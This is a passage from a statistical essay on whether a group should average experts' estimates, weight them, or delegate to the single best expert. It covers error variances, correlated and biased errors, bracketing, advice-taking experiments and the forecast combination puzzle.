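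The choice between averaging and relying on the better forecaster is closer in Michigan. In the later comparison of the state's forecasters, the House agency's average error was 1.24 times the Treasury's. If the standard deviations of their errors have about the same ratio, a simple average of the two forecasts beats the Treasury's alone only when the correlation between their errors is below about 0.6. Two agencies that use much the same data could easily have a higher correlation than that.

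Davis-Stober and colleagues are more optimistic about plain averages. They find that the crowd's advantage over an individual rarely depends on how the group combines its judgments or how it picks the individual. But they compare the crowd with a randomly drawn member rather than the best one. If the draw picks A with probability p and otherwise picks B or C with equal chances, its expected error is p + 6.5(1 − p). The plain average's expected error is 1.56, so it loses to A but beats any draw that picks A less than about 90% of the time. Davis-Stober and colleagues accept that a plain average can lose to a skilled draw, but they prove that some set of weights fixed in advance always makes the crowd wise.

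They also work out that the ideal crowd has members whose judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, rather than independent. It can therefore be better to recruit a less skilled person who errs differently. Suppose A, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, can be averaged with either B or C. B's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8 with A's, while C's have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a correlation of −0.2 with A's. Averaging A with B gives an error variance of 1.09, and averaging A with C gives 0.73.

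Experts whose errors are negatively correlated are hard to find, at least in forecasting. Armstrong writes in his chapter *Combining Forecasts* (2001) that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so. In *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, Elliott (2011) found negatively correlated errors in only one of 1,229 pairs of participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters.

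### How much the best weights add to a plain average

The best weights may also improve little on a plain average. Elliott shows that equal weights are optimal whenever every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum, which means that each expert's error has the same covariance with the error of the group's average. Equal variances and equal correlations are sufficient for this but not necessary. For example, equal weights are still best for four equally precise forecasters seated around a table if the errors of every neighbouring pair have one correlation and those of every opposite pair have another.

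Professional forecasters seem to be fairly close to equally precise. In Elliott's data on forecasts of real gross domestic product, most pairs had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors. He suggests the variances are similar because poor forecasters tend to drop out of the survey. In *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, Elliott and Liao (2025) generated random correlation matrices for small groups of equally precise forecasters, ruling out negative correlations and negative weights. In the vast majority of cases, the plain average's mean squared error was less than 5% above that of the best weights, even though the best weights were known exactly.

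That 5% depends partly on their measure of mean squared error, which includes a shock that no forecaster could have predicted, with the same variance as each forecaster's own noise. No choice of weights can remove the shock, so including it makes every percentage difference smaller. In one of their least favourable cases for averaging, two of eight forecasters have unrelated errors and the other six nearly duplicate one another. The best weighting averages the two and gives the six no weight, for a mean squared error of 1.50, compared with 1.73 for the plain average. Without the shock, the figures would be 0.50 and 0.73, a much larger relative difference.

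Assuming equal precision also excludes the case where a group would most want to delegate. Elliott and Liao say that weighting yields large gains only when one forecaster or subgroup is much better than the rest, or when errors are negatively correlated. As an intermediate option, a group could drop some members and average the others. With A, B and C, however, the best subset is A alone.

### Weights that are only roughly right

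A group may know roughly which experts are better without knowing their exact error variances. In *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, Klein and Sprenger ask how accurate unequal weights have to be to beat the plain average. They prove two sufficient conditions for the case where experts are unbiased and their errors are independent.

Weights beat the plain average if they rank the experts correctly and no expert's weight exceeds another's by a larger factor than under the best weights. The best weights are in the ratio 4 to 1 for A and B, and 9 to 4 for B and C. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are much closer to equal, but they still reduce the error variance from 1.56 under the plain average to 0.97.

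The alternative condition is that each weight lies between 1/n and its best value. This allows the group to get the ranking partly wrong. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 put C ahead of the more precise B and still give an error variance of 1.22.

Martini and Sprenger summarise the ratio condition by saying that it is enough to rank the experts' competence correctly. This leaves out the limit on how far apart the weights can be. If two experts have error variances of 1 and 1.5, weights of 0.95 and 0.05 rank them correctly but give an error variance of 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the plain average. Delegating to the better expert, which gives the other no weight, is the extreme case of this mistake. The results also compare weighting only with the plain average, not with the best expert. Weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 on A, B and C satisfy the ratio condition, but their error variance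 of 1.21 is higher than A's.

Klein and Sprenger show that these results still hold when experts' errors are correlated, if all error covariances are zero or positive and the members with larger weights have lower covariances with everyone else. These conditions are met when every pair has the same positive correlation and the weights rank the experts correctly, because more precise experts have smaller standard deviations and therefore lower covariances. The results also hold when only a subgroup has correlated errors, if those errors meet the same conditions and the subgroup's average weight is no higher than the whole group's.

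Inverse-variance weights can do worse than a plain average when the best expert's errors are the most correlated with the others'. Suppose expert A has a standard deviation of 1 and two colleagues each have a standard deviation of 1.1. A's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each colleague's, while the colleagues' errors are uncorrelated with each other. The inverse-variance weights then give an error variance of 0.69, slightly higher than the plain average's 0.67.

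Klein and Sprenger also let the members set the weights themselves. Each member knows their own error variance, v, and assumes that a typical colleague's is s². The member then claims the weight they would deserve in a group of such colleagues, s²/(s² + (n − 1)v), and the group scales the claims to add up to one. The result is always more accurate than the plain average if the members' variances differ. It improves as the s² that everyone assumes gets smaller, even if that value is far too low. For A, B and C, the error variance is 1.43 if they all assume s² = 100, 0.85 if they assume 4 and 0.75 if they assume 1. When s² is large, every member claims almost all the weight, so the scaled weights are nearly equal.

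This works only because the members judge themselves correctly and make the same assumption about a typical colleague. If C mistakenly believed his own error variance was 1, like A's, while everyone assumed s² = 1, C would get as much weight as A. C's overconfidence alone would raise the error variance of the combined estimate to 1.92, which is worse than the plain average.

### How bias changes the comparison

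If all the experts share a bias, the group's estimate has the same bias under every rule, because the weights add up to one. If A, B and C all tend to estimate two units too high, this adds 4 to each rule's mean squared error, so A alone has 5.00, the best weights have 4.73 and the plain average has 5.56. The absolute differences between the rules don't change, as Klein and Sprenger show for any shared bias, but A's mean squared error is now less than 6% higher than that of the best weights, compared with 36% without the bias.

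Opposite biases strongly favour averaging. Klein and Sprenger give the example of an environmentalist and a company employee who estimate the effect of industrial development on a habitat, both honestly and with the same information. Suppose their biases are +3 and −2, and their remaining errors are independent with a variance of 1. Their mean squared errors are then 10 and 5, while their average has a mean squared error of 0.75. Hendry and Clements (2002) accept that combining forecasts helps in such cases, but doubt that such cases explain much of its success, since it is unclear why anyone would build a systematically biased model, and there are other ways to correct a bias. If the group knew the two biases, it could subtract them before averaging and reduce the mean squared error to 0.5.

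Weighting by variance alone is dangerous when an expert is precise but biased, because it favours consistent experts even when they are consistently wrong. Suppose only A is biased, by two units, and the group doesn't correct for it.

| Rule | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| A alone | 5.00 |
| B alone | 4.00 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 2.89 |
| Equal weighting | 2.00 |
| Weights that take A's bias into account | 1.78 |

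Inverse-variance weighting gives A 73% of the weight, so the combined estimate keeps most of A's bias. It does worse than the plain average once A's bias exceeds about 1.4 units. The weights in the last row are inversely proportional to each expert's mean squared error, which is correct when only one expert is biased. They give B the largest weight, 45%, and A 36%. When several experts are biased, the group has to add each expert's squared bias to that expert's variance, and the product of each pair's biases to that pair's error covariance, before applying the general formula.

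Klein and Sprenger show that weighting beats the plain average if the weights meet one of their conditions for unbiased experts and also make the group's bias smaller than equal weighting would. Weighting does worse than the plain average if it raises the group's squared bias by more than the plain average's error variance. This happens in the example, where the weights raise the squared bias by 1.71 and the plain average's error variance is 1.56.

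A group may suspect a bias without knowing its size or direction. Pilgrim and Becker suggest treating that uncertainty as part of the expert's error variance, which would lower the weight of someone like A. This is reasonable if the experts' biases are unrelated. If they all had the same training, their unknown biases are likely to be in the same direction, and the group should raise the covariances as well.

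Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a weighted combination is almost always better than the single best member, even if the members are biased, because the reduction in variance makes up for the bias the others add. They make an exception for problems on which the group can identify the best member with certainty, such as some problems with a demonstrable solution. If one member has solved an equation, for example, there is no reason to average that answer with the others.

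### The cost of asking one more expert

So far every estimate has been free. In practice experts charge fees, take time and delay decisions, and a group that delegates has to pay for only one estimate. Adding an independent expert with error variance v to a combination with variance V lowers the variance by

V²/(V + v).

The benefit of adding an expert therefore shrinks as the combination gets better. If the group starts with A, adding B lowers the error variance by 0.2, but then adding C lowers it by only 0.065. Suppose each estimate costs c, measured in the same units as squared error. If c is above 0.2, the group should ask A alone. If c is between 0.065 and 0.2, it should ask A and B, and if c is below 0.065, it should ask all three. Delegation can thus be rational even when the group knows that weighting would be more accurate. A group that insists on equal weights shouldn't ask B even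 if B's estimate is free, because averaging it with A's raises the error variance from 1 to 1.25.

For equally precise experts with error variance v and a common correlation r, going from n estimates to n + 1 lowers the variance of the average by v(1 − r)/(n(n + 1)). If another expert is worth asking only when this reduction is at least c, the best number to ask is close to √(v(1 − r)/c). With v = 9 and c = 0.25, a group should ask six experts if their errors are independent, four if the correlation is 0.5 and two if it is 0.9. Elliott shows that when a large number of forecasts share a common error, the best weights do no better than the plain average, because only the shared error remains in both.

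The group should also ask more people when errors are more costly. If errors become four times as costly and the price of an estimate stays the same, c falls to a quarter of its value in units of squared error, and the group should ask about twice as many people. A state might reasonably pay three agencies to forecast its main source of revenue but have one official forecast the revenue from a minor fee.

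*Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) discusses an algorithm suited to cases where consulting experts is expensive. In each round, it consults one expert, follows the advice and updates its rating of that expert from the result. This minimizes consultations, but the algorithm never combines advice, so it can't outperform the best expert. It also learns about only one expert per round, so it is slow to identify the best one.

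## Picking the best expert when nobody is sure who it is

In January 2006, Wall Street Journal readers could see that Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate of roughly 50 economists over the previous six months. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) reports that his forecasts for the first half of 2006 ranked 34th for growth in gross domestic product and 32nd for inflation. One case proves little, but this one is consistent with luck. If 50 forecasters were equally skilled, one of them would still lead in every period, and a company that followed the latest leader would get a forecaster no better than the rest.

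The value of delegation therefore depends on how likely the group is to pick the right person.

### How sure a group has to be

Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for revising judgment*, modelled this choice for two judges, comparing the estimates of whichever judge seems better with the average of both. Their PAR model is named after its three inputs: the probability of picking the better judge, the gap in accuracy between the two, and the redundancy of their information, meaning how much of it they share.

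The trade-off is easy to work out for squared error if both judges are unbiased and their errors are independent. Let the better judge have an error variance of 1 and the other k², and let p be the probability of picking the better one. Choosing then has an expected squared error of p + (1 − p)k², while the average has (1 + k²)/4. Choosing wins if

p > (3k² − 1) / (4(k² − 1)).

The right-hand side equals 3/4 + 1/(2(k² − 1)), so it never falls below 75%. If the worse judge has a very large variance, picking him gives a variance of k² and averaging gives about a quarter of that, so choosing one judge beats averaging only if the group picks the worse one less than a quarter of the time. If the variance ratio is below 3, averaging beats even the better judge, so choosing is worse however likely the group is to pick him.

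These percentages were derived for squared error. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) point out in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that Soll and Larrick's model uses average absolute error instead. The table gives the break-even probability for both measures, and the last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| Ratio of error variances | Squared error, independent errors | Squared error, correlation of 0.5 | Absolute error, independent errors |
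|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | averaging always wins | 90% | averaging always wins |
| 3 | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 4 | 92% | 75% | 88% |
| 9 | 81% | 72% | 71% |
| 25 | 77% | 72% | 61% |

Absolute error favors choosing more than squared error does because it gives less weight to occasional very large misses. Bednarik and Schultze write that the error measure cannot change which strategy is better. That is right if the group is certain to pick a particular judge, but not if it might pick either. With a variance ratio of 9 and a 75% chance of picking the better judge, choosing has a mean squared error of 3.0 and averaging has 2.5. But choosing has the lower average absolute error, at 1.50 times the better judge's compared with 1.58 times for averaging.

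Averaging also reduces error less when the experts' errors are correlated, so a legislator can be less sure who the better expert is and still do better by delegating. If the House agency's errors in Michigan have a standard deviation 1.24 times the Treasury's and the correlation is 0.8, the legislator needs to be about 76% sure of picking the better agency for delegation to beat averaging.

A track record can provide the required confidence when one judge is much more accurate than the other. Suppose a group picks whichever of two judges had the smaller total squared error on past questions, and the judges' errors are independent and normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The group picks the better judge 70% of the time after one question, 80% after two, 90% after four and 94% after six, so it needs five or six questions to reach the break-even point of 92%. With standard deviations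 of 1 and 3, two questions are enough.

### Estimates on opposite sides of the truth

Suppose the true value is 100 and two judges say 90 and 104. They miss by 10 and 4, or 7 on average, but the average of their estimates is 97, which misses by 3. If they had said 110 and 104, the average would have been 107, which misses by 7, the same as the judges' average miss. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call it bracketing when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. With bracketing, the average's absolute error is smaller than the judges' average miss, and the difference equals the smaller of their two errors.

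The PAR model uses the bracketing rate, the share of questions on which two judges bracket the truth, to measure redundancy. The three inputs then fit into one line. Let a be the worse judge's average absolute error divided by the better judge's, b the bracketing rate, and s the average size of the smaller error when the judges bracket the truth, in units of the better judge's average error. Choosing beats averaging if

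(p − ½)(a − 1) > b × s.

Both sides measure the group's gain over picking a judge at random. The left side is the gain from recognising the better judge, and the right side is the gain from averaging. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so averaging is better unless the judges never bracket the truth.

Two unbiased judges with independent, symmetric errors bracket the truth, meaning their estimates fall on opposite sides of it, half the time. If the errors are normal with a correlation of 0.5, the rate falls to a third, and at 0.8 it is about 20%. A shared bias also lowers the rate. If both judges tend to guess one unit too high and have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, they bracket the truth only 27% of the time. According to Herzog and Hertwig's *Think Twice and Then* (2014), if the worse judge's average error is 30% larger than the better judge's, averaging beats choosing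 at bracketing rates of about 35% or more, even for someone who always knows which judge is better.

Many people believe that the average of two estimates is no more accurate than the average judge. In four experiments, Larrick and Soll found this belief common whether people reasoned from summary figures, from specific pairs of estimates or in the abstract. It was less common when the judges bracketed the truth more often or when the presentation made the bracketing easier to see. In the fourth experiment, they traced the belief partly to faulty rules of inference and partly to difficulty working through the possible cases. They add that everyday life may offer few chances to learn otherwise, which seems plausible, since people rarely calculate what the average of several opinions would have been.

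Mannes and colleagues found the same mistake in a simpler test. They told 96 adults about five committee members who forecast attendance at a film series and missed by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. When asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be, 67 of the adults said 30 people. If the errors were independent, unbiased and normally distributed, the answer would be about 15. That is still worse than the best forecaster's 10, so someone who knew the ranking would be right to choose her over the average. But someone who believes the average misses by 30 will try to pick the best forecaster even with very little idea of who she is.

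### What people do with a second opinion

Soll and Larrick also studied how people revise their own estimates. In such experiments, a participant usually estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. In one of Soll and Larrick's tasks, participants estimated the average salaries of graduates from different business schools.

Earlier studies typically reported that people move about 30% of the way towards the advice, which looks like a weighted average with a bias towards oneself. Soll and Larrick plotted the individual answers and found peaks at 0%, 50% and 100%, so much of that 30% came from people sometimes keeping their own estimate and sometimes adopting the adviser's. In one representative study, participants kept their own estimate 36.1% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10.0% of the time and averaged the two, defined as moving between 40% and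 60% of the way, only 17.5% of the time. Across four experiments, according to Bednarik and Schultze's summary, people chose one of the two estimates in close to half of the cases and averaged in about a fifth.

The difference between those two behaviours matters a great deal for accuracy. If a person and his adviser make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, always giving the advice a weight of 0.3 leaves him with an error variance of 0.58, not far above the 0.50 from averaging the two estimates. If he instead keeps his own estimate 70% of the time and adopts the adviser's the other 30%, the average weight is the same, but his error variance stays at 1 unless he can tell when the advice is better than his own estimate.

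Most of Soll and Larrick's participants could not tell well enough who was more accurate, and would have made better estimates by always averaging. Soll and Larrick accept that mixing averaging and choosing can work very well, but conclude that people generally don't match the strategy to the situation.

Herzog and Hertwig measured the loss in a related setting, where the second opinion was the participant's own. They asked 285 students in Basel 20 questions, such as what percentage of the world's population aged 15 or older can read and write. The students answered each question twice, in some conditions thinking of reasons why their first answer might be wrong before giving the second. They then gave a final answer with both earlier ones in view. On questions where they did not combine their two answers, only 42% of the students did better than their own average would have. Over all questions,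 final answers missed by 17 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the condition, and averaging would have reduced this by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. The gain was small because one person's two guesses share most of their errors, and the students' guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth only 14% to 22% of the time. Choosing wrongly between two different people's answers usually adds more error.

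People seem to combine estimates more sensibly when none of the estimates is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) compared people who revised their own estimate with people who combined the estimates of two others, and gave both groups the same feedback on past accuracy. The first group often ignored the advice, while the second averaged. Soll and Mannes tested two popular explanations, that people know the reasons for their own view but not for the adviser's and that they overrate themselves, but neither adequately explained the results. A committee that wants to delegate might therefore do better to let an outsider pick the representative than to let members argue for themselves, although the experiment didn't test that.

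Frequent feedback may also encourage averaging. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people estimated the proportion of blue and orange in a moving pattern, saw a machine's estimate and then answered again. They learned the true proportion after every trial. A simple averaging model described their behaviour best. The task differs from Soll and Larrick's in several ways, including the machine adviser and the many near-identical questions, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

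### Whether groups recognise their best member

A group can compensate for the risk of delegation if its members are good at judging one another. Mannes and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found it mixed. In some studies, the members whom others regarded as experts were more accurate, though the correlations were not large. Other studies found no relationship or a negative one. Mannes and colleagues infer that people can reliably pick out the better members of a group but not the best one, which favors averaging a few top judges over relying on one.

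How easy it is to identify the best member depends on the task. On very easy or very hard questions, everyone does about equally well or badly, so no member is clearly best. Mannes and colleagues think that questions with a demonstrable answer are rare in organisations. On other questions, people often judge expertise by how confident someone sounds, how much they talk or how much information they have, and these cues can mislead.

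Agreement is a more interesting cue because it has a sound statistical basis. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, explain that if two people make independent errors and both do better than chance, they agree more often the more accurate either of them is. In some of their experiments, participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots and were right about 71% of the time before any advice. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time would agree with such a participant on 63% of trials, and one who is right 60% of the time would agree on 54%. A difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy therefore produces a difference of only 8 points in agreement. An adviser who merely repeated the participant's answer would agree every time but be right only 71% of the time.

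Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine experiments, with 360 participants after exclusions, to see which advisers people choose. Participants first worked with each of two computerised advisers in turn and then chose, question by question, whose advice to see. The advisers differed in accuracy, in how often they agreed with the participant, or in both, in which case one was more accurate and the other agreed more often. One task used the dots, without feedback. The other asked for the dates of twentieth-century events, and only some participants learned the right answer after each question.

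Without feedback, people could still tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they also leaned towards advisers who tended to agree with them, and their preferences varied widely when they had to choose between accuracy and agreement. With feedback, they overwhelmingly chose the accurate adviser, although they had seen no more than 15 answers from each beforehand. This is encouraging for groups that track their members' accuracy. It is weaker evidence about real committees, whose members have to compare several colleagues, and often themselves, on questions that may take years to resolve.

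For numerical estimates, a group of three could in principle identify its best member from disagreements alone. If the errors are unbiased and independent, the average squared distance between two members' estimates is the sum of their error variances. If A, B and C have variances of 1, 4 and 9, the average squared distances are 5 for A and B, 10 for A and C, and 13 for B and C. A's variance is half of 5 + 10 − 13, which is 1, and the same method gives the other two variances.

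The method fails when some members tend to make the same mistakes. If B's and C's errors have a correlation of one third, the distance between them falls from 13 to 9, and the calculation gives variances of 3 for A, 2 for B and 7 for C. B now looks like the best member only because its errors resemble C's. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people make a similar error. They underrate independent opinions that appear to conflict, and they gain confidence from a consensus that exists only because the opinions aren't independent. As a result, they can be more confident in their less accurate judgments.

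### Rough weights instead of a choice

Someone who is unsure which of two judges is better can weight their estimates by how accurate each judge seems, instead of taking a simple average or delegating to one judge. Bednarik and Schultze asked how well this works when the person is wrong about the judges' relative accuracy. They assumed that both estimates are unbiased and independent, and that the person misjudges the ratio of the two error variances by some factor.

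A weighted average can beat the better judge alone even when the weights are far from optimal. With variances of 1 and 4, any weight on the better judge between 0.6 and 1 does so. At 0.7 or 0.9, the error variance is 0.85, close to the minimum of 0.80 at a weight of 0.8. Someone who thought the variance ratio was only 1.5 would choose a weight of 0.6. In general, if the true ratio is R, inverse-variance weights based on a guess beat the better judge alone whenever the guess is above (R − 1)/2, a little under half the true value.

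Overestimating the ratio does little harm if the group knows who is better. When the true ratio R is 3 or more, any guess above 1 beats the plain average. When R is below 3, the guess has to lie between 1 and (3R − 1)/(3 − R), which is 1 to 5 for a true ratio of 2 but only 1 to 1.44 for a true ratio of 1.2. The narrow range for small ratios agrees with Bednarik and Schultze's conclusion that averaging is better when differences in ability are small or hard to detect. They found that choosing beats weighting only when the gap is large and the person recognises who is better but severely underestimates by how much.

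They also tested a more sophisticated rule, which averages the estimates until one judge's error variance seems to be at most a third of the other's, then uses only that judge. Weighting did better over a wide range, mainly because the rule switches too early when people overestimate the difference in accuracy. Suppose the judges' error variances are 1 and 2, but someone estimates the ratio as 3.5 instead of 2. The rule uses only the better judge, which gives an error variance of 1, while averaging would give 0.75 and weights based on the same wrong ratio would give 0.70.

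The remaining risk is that the group gives more weight to the worse judge. The next table shows what happens when two judges have variances of 1 and 4 and the group may have mixed them up. It lists the weights on the judge the group believes is better and on the other judge.

| Rule | 60% chance of being right | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate (1 and 0) | 2.20 | 1.75 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
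| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.52 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Weights of 0.65 and 0.35 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Equal weighting | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Delegating to one expert beats the plain average only if the group has a 92% chance of picking the better expert. The required chance falls to 75% with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and to 63% with weights of 0.65 and 0.35. A group can therefore use a weak hunch about who is better, as long as it shifts the weights only slightly from equal.

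A simple formula gives the right size for that move. A group that knew for certain which judge was better would raise her weight from 0.5 to 0.8, a shift of 0.3. If the group has a probability p of being right, it should multiply that shift by 2p − 1. At 75%, this halves the shift to 0.15 and gives weights of 0.65 and 0.35. At 60%, the shift is only 0.06. The group gets the same weights if it first averages each judge's error variance over its uncertainty. At 75%, the favoured judge has an expected error variance of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 and the other has 3.25, so weighting them in inverse proportion to these variances again gives 0.65 and 0.35. If the judges are independent and unbiased, putting all the weight on one of them is therefore never the best response to doubt about who is better.

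Bednarik and Schultze stress that two judges are an easy case, because a person has to estimate only one ratio. A group of ten requires nine ratios if the errors are independent, and 45 correlations as well if they are not. Mistakes in these estimates accumulate, which is why unequal weights that work well for a pair are often less accurate than the plain average in a larger group.

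## Estimating the weights from past errors

A real group has to calculate its weights from a limited record of past errors. A different set of past questions would have produced different weights, so the weights also contain error. If the record is short, that error can reduce the group's accuracy by more than weighting improves it.

### When estimated weights beat a single source

Suppose two laboratories each measure the same quantity several times, with unbiased, independent and normally distributed errors. A statistician can estimate each laboratory's error variance from the spread of its measurements, then combine the two laboratories' averages, weighting each in inverse proportion to its estimated variance. Graybill and Deal (1959) claimed that the combination has a smaller error variance than either average, whatever the true variances, if and only if both laboratories have made at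 least 11 measurements. *Performance of the Graybill–Deal Estimator via Pitman Closeness Criterion* (Nie, Sinha and Hedayat, 2018) gives the corrected condition, which also allows 10 measurements from one laboratory if the other has made at least 19.

Using only one laboratory's average is delegation, so the theorem directly compares weighting with delegation. The result strongly favors weighting because the group doesn't have to know which source is better to outperform someone who knows and relies on that source alone.

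Experts usually give one estimate per question rather than a sample. Nair (1980), in *Variance and Distribution of the Graybill-Deal Estimator of the Common Mean*, analysed this case, with two single estimates and a separate estimate of each one's error variance. The requirement depends on the number of independent errors behind each variance estimate. Eleven measurements provide only ten, because the statistician has to measure their spread around their own average. A group that knows its two experts are unbiased doesn't lose one this way, so it needs ten past errors from each, or nine from one and 18 from the other.

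These odd-looking numbers come from the case where one expert is far more precise than the other. The worse expert then deserves a tiny weight, and the gain from including that expert is also tiny, so a mistake in the weight can easily wipe it out. Let the better expert have an error variance of 1 and the worse one a very large variance V. If the worse expert gets a small weight w, the combined variance is about 1 − 2w + w²V, and the best w is about 1/V. Write the estimated weight as F/V, so that F would be 1 if the estimate were perfect. Weighting then beats the better expert if the average of F² is less than twice the average of F. With normal errors, m past errors from the better expert and n from the worse one, this works out as

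(m − 2)(n − 8) > 16.

At exactly 16, weighting and delegation tie in this approximation, and the theorem counts the tie in favor of weighting. Either expert could be the better one, so the condition must also hold with m and n swapped. Ten errors from each expert give exactly 16, as do 18 from the better expert and 9 from the worse. If only eight errors are recorded for one expert, the condition fails however many are recorded for the other.

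The same sample sizes are enough for any number of independent sources, and weighting all of them then also beats weighting any subset. Nie and colleagues also describe a weaker standard, which requires the combination to be at least as close to the truth as a single source only half the time. Two sources with five measurements each meet this standard, because an occasional very bad weight counts as one loss, however large the resulting error.

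The table gives the error variance of two unbiased, independent experts with normal errors when the group estimates the inverse-variance weights from past errors.

| Past errors from each expert | Variances 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
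| True variances known | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

The better expert alone has a variance of 1 in every column. The estimated weights do worse than that expert only with five past errors and variances of 1 and 9. Even then, a group that used the same record to choose a representative would do worse than the weights, because it would pick the wrong expert about 1.5% of the time, raising its expected error to 1.12.

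The guarantee that estimated weights beat delegation doesn't extend to the plain average, which beats estimated weights whenever the experts are equally precise. The guarantee also requires the experts' errors to be independent. When errors are correlated, delegation can beat inverse-variance weighting even if the group knows both experts' variances exactly.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have mostly worked with correlated forecasts, and they have repeatedly found that equal weights beat estimated optimal weights on new data. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. It looked puzzling because the weights can be calculated with a simple regression, which usually works well. Consensus Economics, which sells combined forecasts, appears to use plain averages.

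Elliott tested the puzzle on forecasts of real gross domestic product from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. He formed all 9,015 possible groups of three forecasters who had answered in at least 15 of the same quarters. He estimated the weights from the first two thirds of each group's record and tested them on the rest. The plain average was more accurate than the estimated weights in 64% of the groups. He also tested averaging only the subset of forecasters whose average had been most accurate in the past. Of the three methods, estimated weights were the least accurate in 59% of the groups and the most accurate in 28%.

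Elliott and Liao later repeated the comparison with forecasters who had more than 40 quarters in common. In those 6,648 groups, the plain average did better only about half the time. This fits the idea that short records cause much of the trouble, although the two studies also cover different years.

### How an uncertain weight adds error

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating weights from a finite record. They support this with simulations and a re-examination of a study by Stock and Watson. They find that the plain average's advantage in that study was too small to matter in practice.

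Claeskens and colleagues worked out the cost. Let two unbiased experts give the estimates y₁ and y₂, with weights of w and 1 − w. If the estimated weight w is independent of the current estimates, the error variance of the combination is

V(w̄) + var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂),

where w̄ is the average of w over all the records the group might have had, and V(w̄) is the error variance with the weight fixed at w̄. The extra term is easy to understand. If the experts say 100 and 110, a weight that is off by 0.1 moves the group's estimate by 1. If they both say 100, the weight makes no difference.

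Suppose two experts' errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 2. The best weight on the first expert is 2/3, which gives an error variance of 0.667, compared with 0.75 for equal weights. The difference between the two estimates has a variance of 3, so using an estimated weight w that is right on average adds 3 × var(w) to the error variance. This cancels the gain of 0.083 over equal weights when var(w) reaches 0.028, a standard deviation of about 0.17.

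That standard deviation equals the distance from 2/3 to 1/2 because moving the weight a distance d from its best value adds d² × var(y₁ − y₂) to the error variance, whether or not the errors are correlated. An estimated weight that is right on average therefore gives a lower error variance than the plain average only if its standard deviation is smaller than the distance from the best weight to one half. It improves on the better expert alone only if its standard deviation is smaller than the distance from the best weight to one. In the example, estimated weights do worse than the plain average once their standard deviation exceeds 0.17, but better than delegation until it exceeds 0.33.

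The best strategy thus depends on both the experts and the record of their past errors. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990), in *Combining Forecasts: Operational Adjustments to Theoretically Optimal Rules*, distinguish the "theoretically optimal" formula, which requires the true variances and covariances, from the "operationally optimal" strategy for a group that must estimate them. They chart that strategy for two forecasts and propose a heuristic for choosing which set of parameter estimates to use with larger groups.

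Suppose a group applies the distance rule to two experts, and the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the best weight is 0.6, the group should average, because 0.6 is only 0.1 away from equal weights. If the best weight is 0.75, it should use the estimated weights, and if it is 0.9, it should rely on the better expert alone. The group doesn't know the best weight, so it has to base this choice on a rough idea of how much the experts differ.

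When experts are almost equally accurate, it takes a very long record of past errors to estimate weights that beat the plain average. If two experts are unbiased and independent with normal errors, inverse-variance weights need seven past errors from each expert to do so when the true variance ratio is 2, 23 when it is 1.5, and 119 when it is 1.2. In the later comparison, the average miss of Michigan's House agency was 1.24 times the Treasury's, which suggests a variance ratio of about 1.5. Weighting those two agencies would take about 20 annual forecasts to beat the plain average, even if their errors were independent.

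All the calculations above assume that each expert's precision stays the same, but the agencies' accuracy ranking may well change over 20 years. Inverse-variance weights based on the average misses in the earlier comparison would have given the House agency about 66% of the weight and the Treasury 16%, but the Treasury went on to have the best record. A group can keep up with such changes by using only recent errors, but then it has fewer errors to estimate from.

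Claeskens and colleagues point out that if the group estimates the weights from the same data as the forecasts, the weights and forecasts may be correlated, which can bias the combination even if every forecast is unbiased. This bias was negligible in their simulations, which used 30 past observations to weight two forecasts of an artificial series. Compared with equal weights, the estimated optimal weights raised the error variance by 3% to 4% when the forecasts were similarly accurate and lowered it by about 15% when they differed most.

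Delegation can have a lower error variance than either weighting method in the same simulations. In one case, the error variance was 1.077 with equal weights and 1.049 with estimated optimal weights. The simulation's parameters imply that the better forecast alone would have had a variance of 1.010. Nearly all the weight should have gone to that forecast, and 30 observations were too few to estimate the other's small share precisely.

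### How much there is to gain

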